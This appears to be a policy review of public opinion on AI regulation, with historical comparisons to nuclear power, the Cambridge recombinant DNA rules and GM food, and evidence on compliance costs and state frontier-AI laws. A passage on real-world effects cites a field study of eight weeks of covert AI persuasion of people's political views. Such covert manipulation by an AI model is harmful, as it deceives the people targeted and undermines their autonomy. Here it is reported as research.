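Respondents considered arguments for and against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, so at least a third must have found both sides convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such systems to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among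 Democrats, so it must have been lower among people who belonged to neither party.

All respondents saw both sets of arguments, so the survey can't measure how much either set changed their views. It does show that people can accept that regulation has drawbacks and still want it.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement, in October and November 2024. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

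Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The effects on that figure were

| Statement | Change in demand for intervention |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |

Even after the optimistic statement, about 61% wanted intervention. A text that gave both sides made people more likely to want politicians to act, so the case for caution seems stronger than the case against it. The optimistic statement swayed only people who had been pessimistic beforehand, so it moderated opinions instead of hardening them.

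When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they no longer found a difference between the groups. Each group was so small that the survey could have missed a remaining effect of 3 or 4 points.

These statements were about jobs, which limits what we can learn from them about rules for catastrophic risks. Other messages can lower support for regulation too. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). So a message that makes the technology look better can change what people think of regulation without mentioning it.

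### The argument about China

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found some support for a similar idea. When they showed voters a quotation from David Sacks, without his name, about helping American companies win by cutting red tape, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed.

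But people can accept that competition matters and still support regulation. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more reluctant. The Program for Public Consultation asked about a treaty to ban weapons that kill without human control. Most people found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that enemies might gain an advantage, yet 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% the year before.

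Worry about China can increase support for a treaty. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. They objected to the United States regulating alone. A politician could respond with either fewer rules at home or negotiations abroad.

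None of this research used a control group to measure how many people change their minds when they hear about the race with China or the argument that regulation protects large companies. One woman in Engagious's research asked a good question, "Who's regulating the regulators?", but a single comment can't show how many people such arguments persuade. An experiment could tell a random half of respondents that OpenAI supports a particular bill and compare their support with everyone else's. If support were much lower in the group that was told, suspicion of the companies would be a real obstacle to laws they endorse, including laws in the public interest.

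### Candidates and parties

Toscano and Stone also tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects people's willingness to vote for them. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan, and told each person about one candidate in their district. They randomly varied whether the candidate was a Republican or a Democrat, and whether the candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws, or speed up permits for data centres' power supply. They then asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

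Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state laws hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states, even among voters aligned with their party, but not elsewhere, and Republican voters in Democratic states liked it. That last result seems to conflict with Toscano and Stone's conclusion that "no pro-AI positions" win votes.

The Institute for Family Studies, which published these results, has campaigned against preemption, but the random assignment makes their direction harder to dismiss. The size of the effects is less certain, because people are bad at predicting their own votes and each respondent heard about only one position of one candidate, without competing issues such as the economy, abortion or immigration. In a sense, this repeats the problem of asking about one proposal at a time.

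The experiment shows how a position on AI affects support for a candidate, but not how a party's endorsement affects support for that position, which may matter more in the long run. *How new issues become polarized* used a survey of legislators and case studies to examine early AI policy and found broad support in both parties, partly because neither party had yet given its followers a position to adopt. In an experiment on trade policy, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support for a trade agreement fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Support for AI rules could shift in the same way if the parties take clear opposing sides, especially as confidence in the government to regulate AI already depends on who is president.

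### From answers to actions

To test whether people would act on their opinions, Battiston and colleagues wrote three real petitions on Change.org, one to match each statement, and asked people whether they would sign one. About 43% said yes, but only about 3% of the sample signed. Some of the others may have been in a hurry, since the link came at the end of the survey and led to another website. Still, signing a petition takes much less effort than changing one's vote or going to a meeting. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points.

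Messages probably work less well in ordinary life too. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that two months of covert persuasion by AI barely moved people's opinions. Survey participants read one message with some care and answer immediately, whereas people at home ignore most messages and also hear opposing ones. A 7-point shift like the one from the pessimistic statement is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of one message in a real campaign, although a campaign can repeat its message for months.

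Some researchers now use choices that involve trade-offs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, participants divide a $100 donation between four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. Giving more to one leaves less for the others, so it is harder to support everything.

### Giving people time to think

Most people who answer these surveys have thought about AI rules for a few minutes at most, while citizen panels give their members days to consider them. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, but adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in gender, ethnic origin, social class and similar characteristics. Members learn about the subject, hear from people with different views and interests, and then debate and vote on proposals, as *Artificial intelligence and democracy*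 (2025) explains. A citizens' jury works in much the same way with fewer people.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey participants, give them information and time for discussion, and survey them again. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the result is meant to show what the public *would* think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. That is useful to know, but a government that follows the result may still face voters who never took part and haven't changed their minds. Participants are also limited to options the organisers fixed in advance.

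In 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered how to choose between AI systems that make more accurate decisions and ones that explain their decisions better. Each jury had 18 members, who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy, partly because an explanation helps people notice bias or improve their chances next time. An ordinary poll would probably have found large majorities for both accuracy and explanations in all four cases.

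Learning about AI can make people more supportive of using it. The political scientist Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll on using AI to help decide where refugees should live, which unemployed people should get help and which prisoners should get parole. Participants became more supportive as they learned about these uses, and a comparison with a control group suggests that the event caused this. People can support such uses and still want strict rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI were more likely to think it required regulation.

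Companies have also used the method. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most participants were willing to let chatbots seem human or remember past conversations as long as users knew. But a company that sponsors such an event influences which questions come up, and a panel asked how a chatbot should behave can't easily answer that the company should not release it.

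Taking part in a study can itself affect the result. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares chatbots' influence on people's views with the changes that earlier deliberative polls produced. Half of its twelve topics were about how chatbots should interact with people, and it included a control group partly because just talking to a chatbot might change someone's opinion of chatbots. Panels that use AI to moderate or summarise their discussions of AI have the same problem.

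Small panels can't measure public opinion precisely. Even if 18 jurors were a random sample, a vote among them would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, and a vote among 60 people would have one of about 13. The true uncertainty is greater, because members influence one another and people who agree to give up several days are unusual. Small panels are more useful for the reasons members give than for the percentages. For example, the English jurors' reasons for treating hospitals and courts differently would be worth hearing even if the vote had been closer.

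Those reasons had some effect on policy. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, drew on them for the guidance on explaining AI decisions that it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. Under the guidance, organisations should consider the setting when they decide what to explain. The regulator had asked the juries a narrow question and was already planning to write the guidance.

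A Belgian panel had a broader task and worse timing. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium chose 60 citizens by lottery to discuss the future of AI in Europe over three weekends between February and April 2024. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, before the panel finished, so the panel's recommendations could influence only how governments applied the law and what they did next.

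## How trust shaped the control of nuclear power and biotechnology

Because most surveys question people only once, they can show that people who trust regulators are more comfortable with a technology, but not which attitude came first. The decades of public argument over nuclear power, genetic engineering and genetically modified food give some idea of what happens to a technology when people stop trusting its regulators, and of what restores that trust.

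### An agency with two jobs

In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, to promote a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the urgency of Congress's push mainly to rivalry with other countries, since nobody expected electricity to run short soon. One commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

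The AEC did care about safety, but its officials found it easier to assume that research would eventually solve a safety problem than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts said it lacked the information to be sure that the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before they started the reactor.

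Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and the publication of the experts' reports. It left the AEC in charge of both promoting and regulating nuclear power, partly because congressional staff thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. But by the late 1960s the AEC was itself short of qualified people. Its regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

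The worst damage to trust in the AEC came from a test of emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model reactor core, let its cooling water escape and pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the original leak without reaching the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the result was worrying but far from conclusive. The AEC tried to keep it secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, and rushed out temporary safety rules. Walker and Wellock think this behaviour made it easy to believe critics who said the AEC put promoting nuclear power before safety.

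After that, stricter rules did little for the AEC's reputation. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the limit on radioactive releases from plants to about a hundredth of its previous level, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limit. The Vietnam War had also damaged trust in government generally. One student heard a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic of the AEC and thought the expert sounded good but couldn't be believed, because "He works for the government."

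Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Two agencies replaced it on 19 January 1975, one for energy research and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for regulation (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). People often cite the split as a victory for the AEC's critics, who had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but supporters of nuclear power wanted it too, according to the NRC's *Our History*. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency in the hope of getting plants approved faster.

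It is hard to tell whether the split restored any trust. When pollsters asked about the NRC's handling of its first major crisis, in 1979, 44% of Americans rated it positively and 41% negatively. The AEC might have been rated worse, but there is no comparable figure for it.

### Opinion before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread what was happening. About half the core of one reactor melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area.

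Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls. The table shows how far supporters of building more plants led opponents in the Harris polls.

| Date | Supporters' lead |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
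| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support dipped in the autumn, when a presidential commission's report put the accident back in the news. By January, support had recovered 11 of the 25 points it had lost.

Public support for nuclear power outlasted trust in its regulator. The AEC had lost its credibility by 1971, yet in the mid-1970s supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents by about three to one. The energy crisis may have masked some of the effect of this lost trust by making nuclear power look necessary. Opposition then began to grow before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, and the accident hardly changed that.

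The accident also did little to change people's view of safety. The share who thought nuclear plants very or somewhat safe was 64% in October 1978 and 67% a week after the accident, although the share who chose "very safe" fell by five points. But public trust in the nuclear industry fell to an all-time low after the accident, according to *Nuclear reactions*. If trust and perceived safety were closely linked, they should have fallen together. Perhaps people thought the safety systems had worked but disliked how the company behaved, since majorities accused it of concealing the danger.

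The same accident also had different effects in different countries. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose substantially in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. In France, opposition kept falling, as it had since 1977, even though 76% of French people considered the accident serious or catastrophic.

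The 1986 explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl plant did more lasting harm to American support for nuclear power than the accident at Three Mile Island. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island but firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. American regulators had no responsibility for Chernobyl and American plants did not use its design, so a technology can evidently lose public support in one country because of a regulatory failure in another.

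Nuclear power can regain support without much help from trust in government. Americans were split 49% to 49% on nuclear energy in Gallup (2019), but 61% favoured it in 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* General trust in government stayed near its record low during these years. People are still warier of having a plant nearby, which 53% opposed in Gallup (2026), down from 63% in 2001.

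### Asilomar and the Cambridge moratorium

Biologists tried to avoid the AEC's mistakes by announcing the dangers themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4.

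The NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. That day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory for the more dangerous experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked the university. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. When councillors asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received.

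Robert Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that residents took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt because they assumed scientists would not accept limits on harmless work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium.

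The council also asked for a review board. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) explained in a letter that he had appointed residents from different walks of life, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a doctor and a former mayor, none of whom had done biological research. He wrote that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. A board of biologists would already have had firm opinions, and would have put scientists with an interest in the experiments in control of them. The board he appointed could hire consultants and request documents from Harvard and MIT.

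The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, which failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The council, which had earlier split 5–4 over a temporary pause, then voted unanimously to make the board's rules permanent law, with Vellucci in favor.

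The law doesn't seem to have driven away business. Cambridge extended its rules to private companies in 1981, and the genetic engineering company Biogen still opened a laboratory there. The historian Robin Scheffler argues that clear rules gave lenders and property developers the certainty to invest, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also credits the ordinance, then the strictest in the country, with making the city unexpectedly friendly to business. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. They might have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT, so comparing Cambridge with the eight other cities that passed DNA laws would give better evidence of the law's effect.

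It is also uncertain whether the board made residents more trusting, because nobody seems to have surveyed them before and after. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) claims that residents "feel protected by the process", but that is a regulator's opinion of its own work. Researchers had also found that the weakened bacteria used in most experiments could not colonise a healthy human gut, and many scientists had decided that their original fears were exaggerated. People may have relaxed because of the board, because of this evidence, or because no disaster happened.

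### Mad cow disease and modified crops

European regulators had to answer to the public about genetically modified (GM) food soon after a disaster of their own over BSE, or mad cow disease. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British ministers repeatedly told people that beef was safe to eat despite an epidemic of BSE in cattle. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. Shipments of GM soya began to arrive in Europe later that year.

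Much like the AEC, the British agriculture ministry had a double task. It was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety until 2000, when Britain gave food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. The STEPS Centre's *Safety is just the start if we want good regulation* argues that food scares had already "stripped away public trust" before the GM dispute began, so people were ready to doubt official assurances when a few studies questioned them.

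The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, recorded a fall in support for GM food between 1996 and 1999. In 2010, opponents still outnumbered supporters by almost three to one across the European Union. The timing fits the idea that BSE turned people against GM food, and the disease probably made official assurances less convincing across Europe. But BSE can't explain why some countries were more hostile than others. Britain had by far the most cases, yet its people were more favourable to GM food than the European average in 2010. More than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, over four years before Austria found its first infected cow.

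The British government tried to repair its relationship with the public in 2003 with a national debate called GM Nation?, which held hundreds of public meetings. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* treats such exercises as a response to growing public scepticism of officially approved judgments. Unlike the Cambridge board, the meetings were open to anyone, and they attracted people much more hostile to GM food than the general public. This made it easy for supporters of the technology to dismiss the result.

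### Why trust is easier to lose

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered the best-known explanation of why agencies struggle to regain trust. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the "asymmetry principle". He tested this on 103 college students. The questionnaire, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), listed 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant, such as a year without any reported safety problems or the discovery that officials had covered up a problem. The students decided whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7, treating each event as though it were the only one.

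Bad news had much larger effects than good news. Slovic thought this was partly because failures are visible events, often with victims, while safe operation is mostly a lack of events. People also find bad news more believable, and those who distrust an organisation tend to avoid the contact that might change their minds. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant, with the legal power to shut it down. In Cambridge, too, a citizens' board had settled an argument that the scientists' own rules had not.

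The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the two events differ in how surprising they are as well as in whether they are good or bad. People expect a nuclear plant to go a year without problems, but a cover-up shocks them. Students reacting to a list of headlines may also behave differently from people who follow a real plant for years.

Later studies mostly confirmed the asymmetry but found it less absolute. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food and again found that bad news affected trust more than good news did. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found, in two surveys about nuclear power and food, that people's reactions depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Someone who trusts a regulator may forgive a mistake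 that confirms the suspicions of people who don't. This makes trust more durable than Slovic's findings suggest, but it also means good news will do little to raise trust in an agency that people already distrust.

### Cause or consequence

Governments often hope that a trusted regulator will make people accept a new technology. The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist argued that most people can't judge the dangers of genetic engineering for themselves, so they rely on whether they trust the institutions in charge. In his model, trust leads people to see lower risks and greater benefits, and they accept or reject the technology on that basis. Siegrist and a colleague found that trust and perceived risk were closely related for hazards people knew little about, but not for familiar ones.

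According to the rival theory, people first form a general feeling about GM food, perhaps from their views on nature or big business, and then judge everything connected with it by that feeling. People who like GM food think the risks are small and the regulators are sensible, while people who dislike it think any official who approves it must be incompetent or corrupt.

The two theories predict different patterns in survey data. Suppose that liking GM food has a correlation of 0.6 with trusting its regulators and −0.7 with seeing it as risky, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. If the liking alone explains the other two attitudes, then

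*correlation between trust and perceived risk = 0.6 × (−0.7) = −0.42*

Trust and perceived risk should then be unrelated among people who like GM food equally. In Siegrist's model they should still be related, because trust affects perceived risk directly.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two theories using three sets of British data. They concluded that trust in regulators was more an expression of whether people accepted GM food than a cause of it. If they are right, improving a regulator would probably do little to make a technology popular. But surveys taken at one time can't show which came first. The correlations would be the same if trust in regulators had shaped people's general feeling about GM food, and that feeling had then shaped the risks they saw.

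Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people imaginary news stories about a local hazard. In two experiments, readers saw more risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. Signs of distrust can therefore make a hazard seem more dangerous. However, the experiments varied how other people in the stories felt about the agency, and an angry crowd might reasonably make a reader suspect that the anger was justified.

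Both theories are probably right, but at different stages. A regulator's behaviour matters most when a technology is new and people have no settled opinion of it, as in Cambridge in 1976. Later, people judge the regulator by what they already think of the technology.

American opinion on AI may still be at the early stage. Democrats lost confidence in the government to regulate AI soon after Trump took office, but they became more worried than Republicans about AI itself only later. Siegrist's theory predicts this order if trust takes time to affect perceived risk. But Democrats may instead have come to associate AI with Trump, which would have lowered their opinion of the technology and its regulator together.

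### How far the comparison with AI goes

The AEC's double task is the closest parallel to the US government's position on AI. The government again sees itself in a technological race, and it again wants to promote an industry, use its products in war and protect the public from them. No single agency has all these jobs, but the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, also restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A separate AI regulator would reduce the conflict. But the 1956 objection about finding qualified staff would apply even more strongly, since AI companies can pay far more than a government. The regulator would also depend heavily on what the companies told it, whereas the AEC had its own laboratories and decades of experience with reactors.

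Cambridge's approach is harder to copy. Cambridge Day compares a town hall meeting on AI that the city held in 2025 to the hearings of 1976, but the council could stop Harvard's experiments because the laboratory was inside the city. A town can refuse to host a data centre, just as it could oppose a nuclear plant, but it can't stop its residents from using an AI model trained elsewhere. A citizens' board for frontier AI would need powers from a state or national government, and a moratorium of about seven months, as in Cambridge, would harm a developer much more than it harmed Harvard.

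The hazards also differ. The Cambridge debate was almost entirely about organisms escaping by accident. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people had completely ignored bioterrorism. Deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI, and keeping a model in a secure building does not prevent it if the company also sells access to the public or lets anyone download the model.

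Cambridge's regulators were also lucky, because recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis. An AI regulator may have to announce that a widely used model is dangerous. Slovic's results suggest that the announcement would reduce trust in the regulator even if it had done its job well. The AEC faced a similar choice over its cooling tests, and it probably lost more trust by keeping quiet than it would have by publishing them.

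## Whether regulation has protected established companies

Cambridge's DNA law did not keep biotechnology companies away, but one city is too little evidence to tell whether regulation usually protects established companies. Economists have looked for this effect in privacy law, drug regulation and American regulation as a whole. Their results are mixed and depend a good deal on what the rules require and whom they exempt.

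### Websites and their suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Most websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising space, host videos or count visitors, and these suppliers handle visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018. They visited each site repeatedly through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted.

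| Change from before the law | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25% | +6% |

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies dominate a market. The usual index adds up the squares of their market shares. Suppose one supplier serves 50 websites and five others serve 10 each. The index is then 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. If each small supplier loses three websites, the index rises to about 0.38, although the large supplier has gained none.

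Similarly, after the GDPR, websites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook than smaller suppliers. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so the rise came from the websites' choices rather than the visitors'. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may consider a large supplier better or legally safer. If so, a rule can help a large company even if that company spends as much on compliance as its rivals.

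The reason most of the effect disappeared within seven months is unclear. Websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade, and this growth could have hidden a lasting loss. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. Many app developers did ignore it. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study led by the computer scientist Konrad Kollnig, notes that fewer than 10% of apps asked for the consent the law required. The average Android app contained about as many tracking companies in 2020 as in 2017, and the tracking market was about as concentrated, but this is weak evidence of what a law would do if most companies obeyed it.

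### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger and longer-lasting effects. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps then fell by 47%.

The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people can have missed them. The drop in new launches may have mattered more. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will become popular, so a law that halves the number of launches also prevents many successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which left established apps with fewer serious rivals. Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps,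 not counting the value of better privacy.

But Kollnig and Binns (2022) point out in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google was clearing out its app store at the same time. In December 2017, Google had announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store on one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar drop. Its store had 2.03 million apps in the second quarter of 2018 and 1.96 million in the third, in line with an existing decline.

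There is strong reason to doubt that the GDPR made the apps disappear. Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't (30% against 16%), but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. European developers' apps did not fare clearly worse than others. In the following year 42% of them disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, so either the GDPR affected apps worldwide or something else was responsible.

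The fall in launches is harder to dismiss, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. The fall began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have anticipated the law, or the market may have been maturing. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven reported deciding not to launch an app they had already built. This is evidence of harm, but one in eleven is far too few to explain a fall of half.

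Even if the GDPR caused most of this, AI disclosure laws might not have the same effect. The GDPR added paperwork and also limited a source of income. Of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. A law that requires a company to publish its safety tests doesn't restrict what it can sell.

### Which companies spend the most on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the smallest companies do not spend the largest share of their wages on compliance, as they would if it were mainly a fixed cost. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each company's wages that pays for compliance. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending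 on how broadly they defined compliance.

The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in companies with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest companies and 18% higher than in the largest. If a company with 500 employees spends 2% of its wages on compliance, the smallest would spend about 1.4% and the largest about 1.7%.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions that protect small companies, and the fall to fixed costs that large companies can spread over more employees. They found no sign that uneven enforcement mattered much. On this evidence, regulation puts middle-sized companies at a disadvantage to both small and large ones, including those trying to grow into rivals of the market leaders.

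But the study may understate the burden on newcomers. Its measure doesn't separate the initial cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, as the researchers note in a summary for the Cato Institute. It also can't include companies that never opened because the rules deterred their founders.

If regulation often protected established companies, business formation should have fallen most in the industries where rules multiplied fastest. The share of American workplaces that were new fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, while federal regulation grew. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested whether the two trends were connected. They used a database that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects.

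Researchers found no significant relationship between how heavily an industry was federally regulated and how much its business formation had declined. Business formation had fallen in lightly regulated industries as well as heavily regulated ones, so federal rules are unlikely to be the main cause. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects and for rules that affect an industry through its suppliers.

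This is good evidence against blaming regulation for the national decline, but weaker evidence about any particular law. The effects of a rule that keeps newcomers out of an industry and a rule that helps them enter could cancel out in the average. Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that hygiene rules might make diners more willing to try a new restaurant. Counting words is also a poor measure of cost, since "must publish a phone number" and "must build a second reactor wall" each contain one "must". Other economists using the same database have found fewer new firms, especially small ones, where regulation grew.

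### Whom the AI laws cover

The American state laws have the kind of exemptions that Trebbi and colleagues describe. California's SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Companies that only use or build on another developer's model are outside these laws, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

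In California, a developer above the computation threshold but below $500 million in annual revenue has only basic duties. It must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

Larger developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and use outside evaluators. They must review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new model, they publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, they normally also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could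 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The revenue test counts affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company still meets it. The civil fines apply only to large developers. The law firm Davis Polk notes the same division in New York's RAISE Act, which copies both of California's thresholds.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and a contact before they operate a frontier model in the state, and they must jointly cover the regulator's costs. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

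The original version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The switch from spending to revenue helps newcomers that have raised a lot of money from investors but have few customers, as is usually the case for serious challengers at the frontier early on.

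| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the safety rules | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

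(New York shares California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger.)

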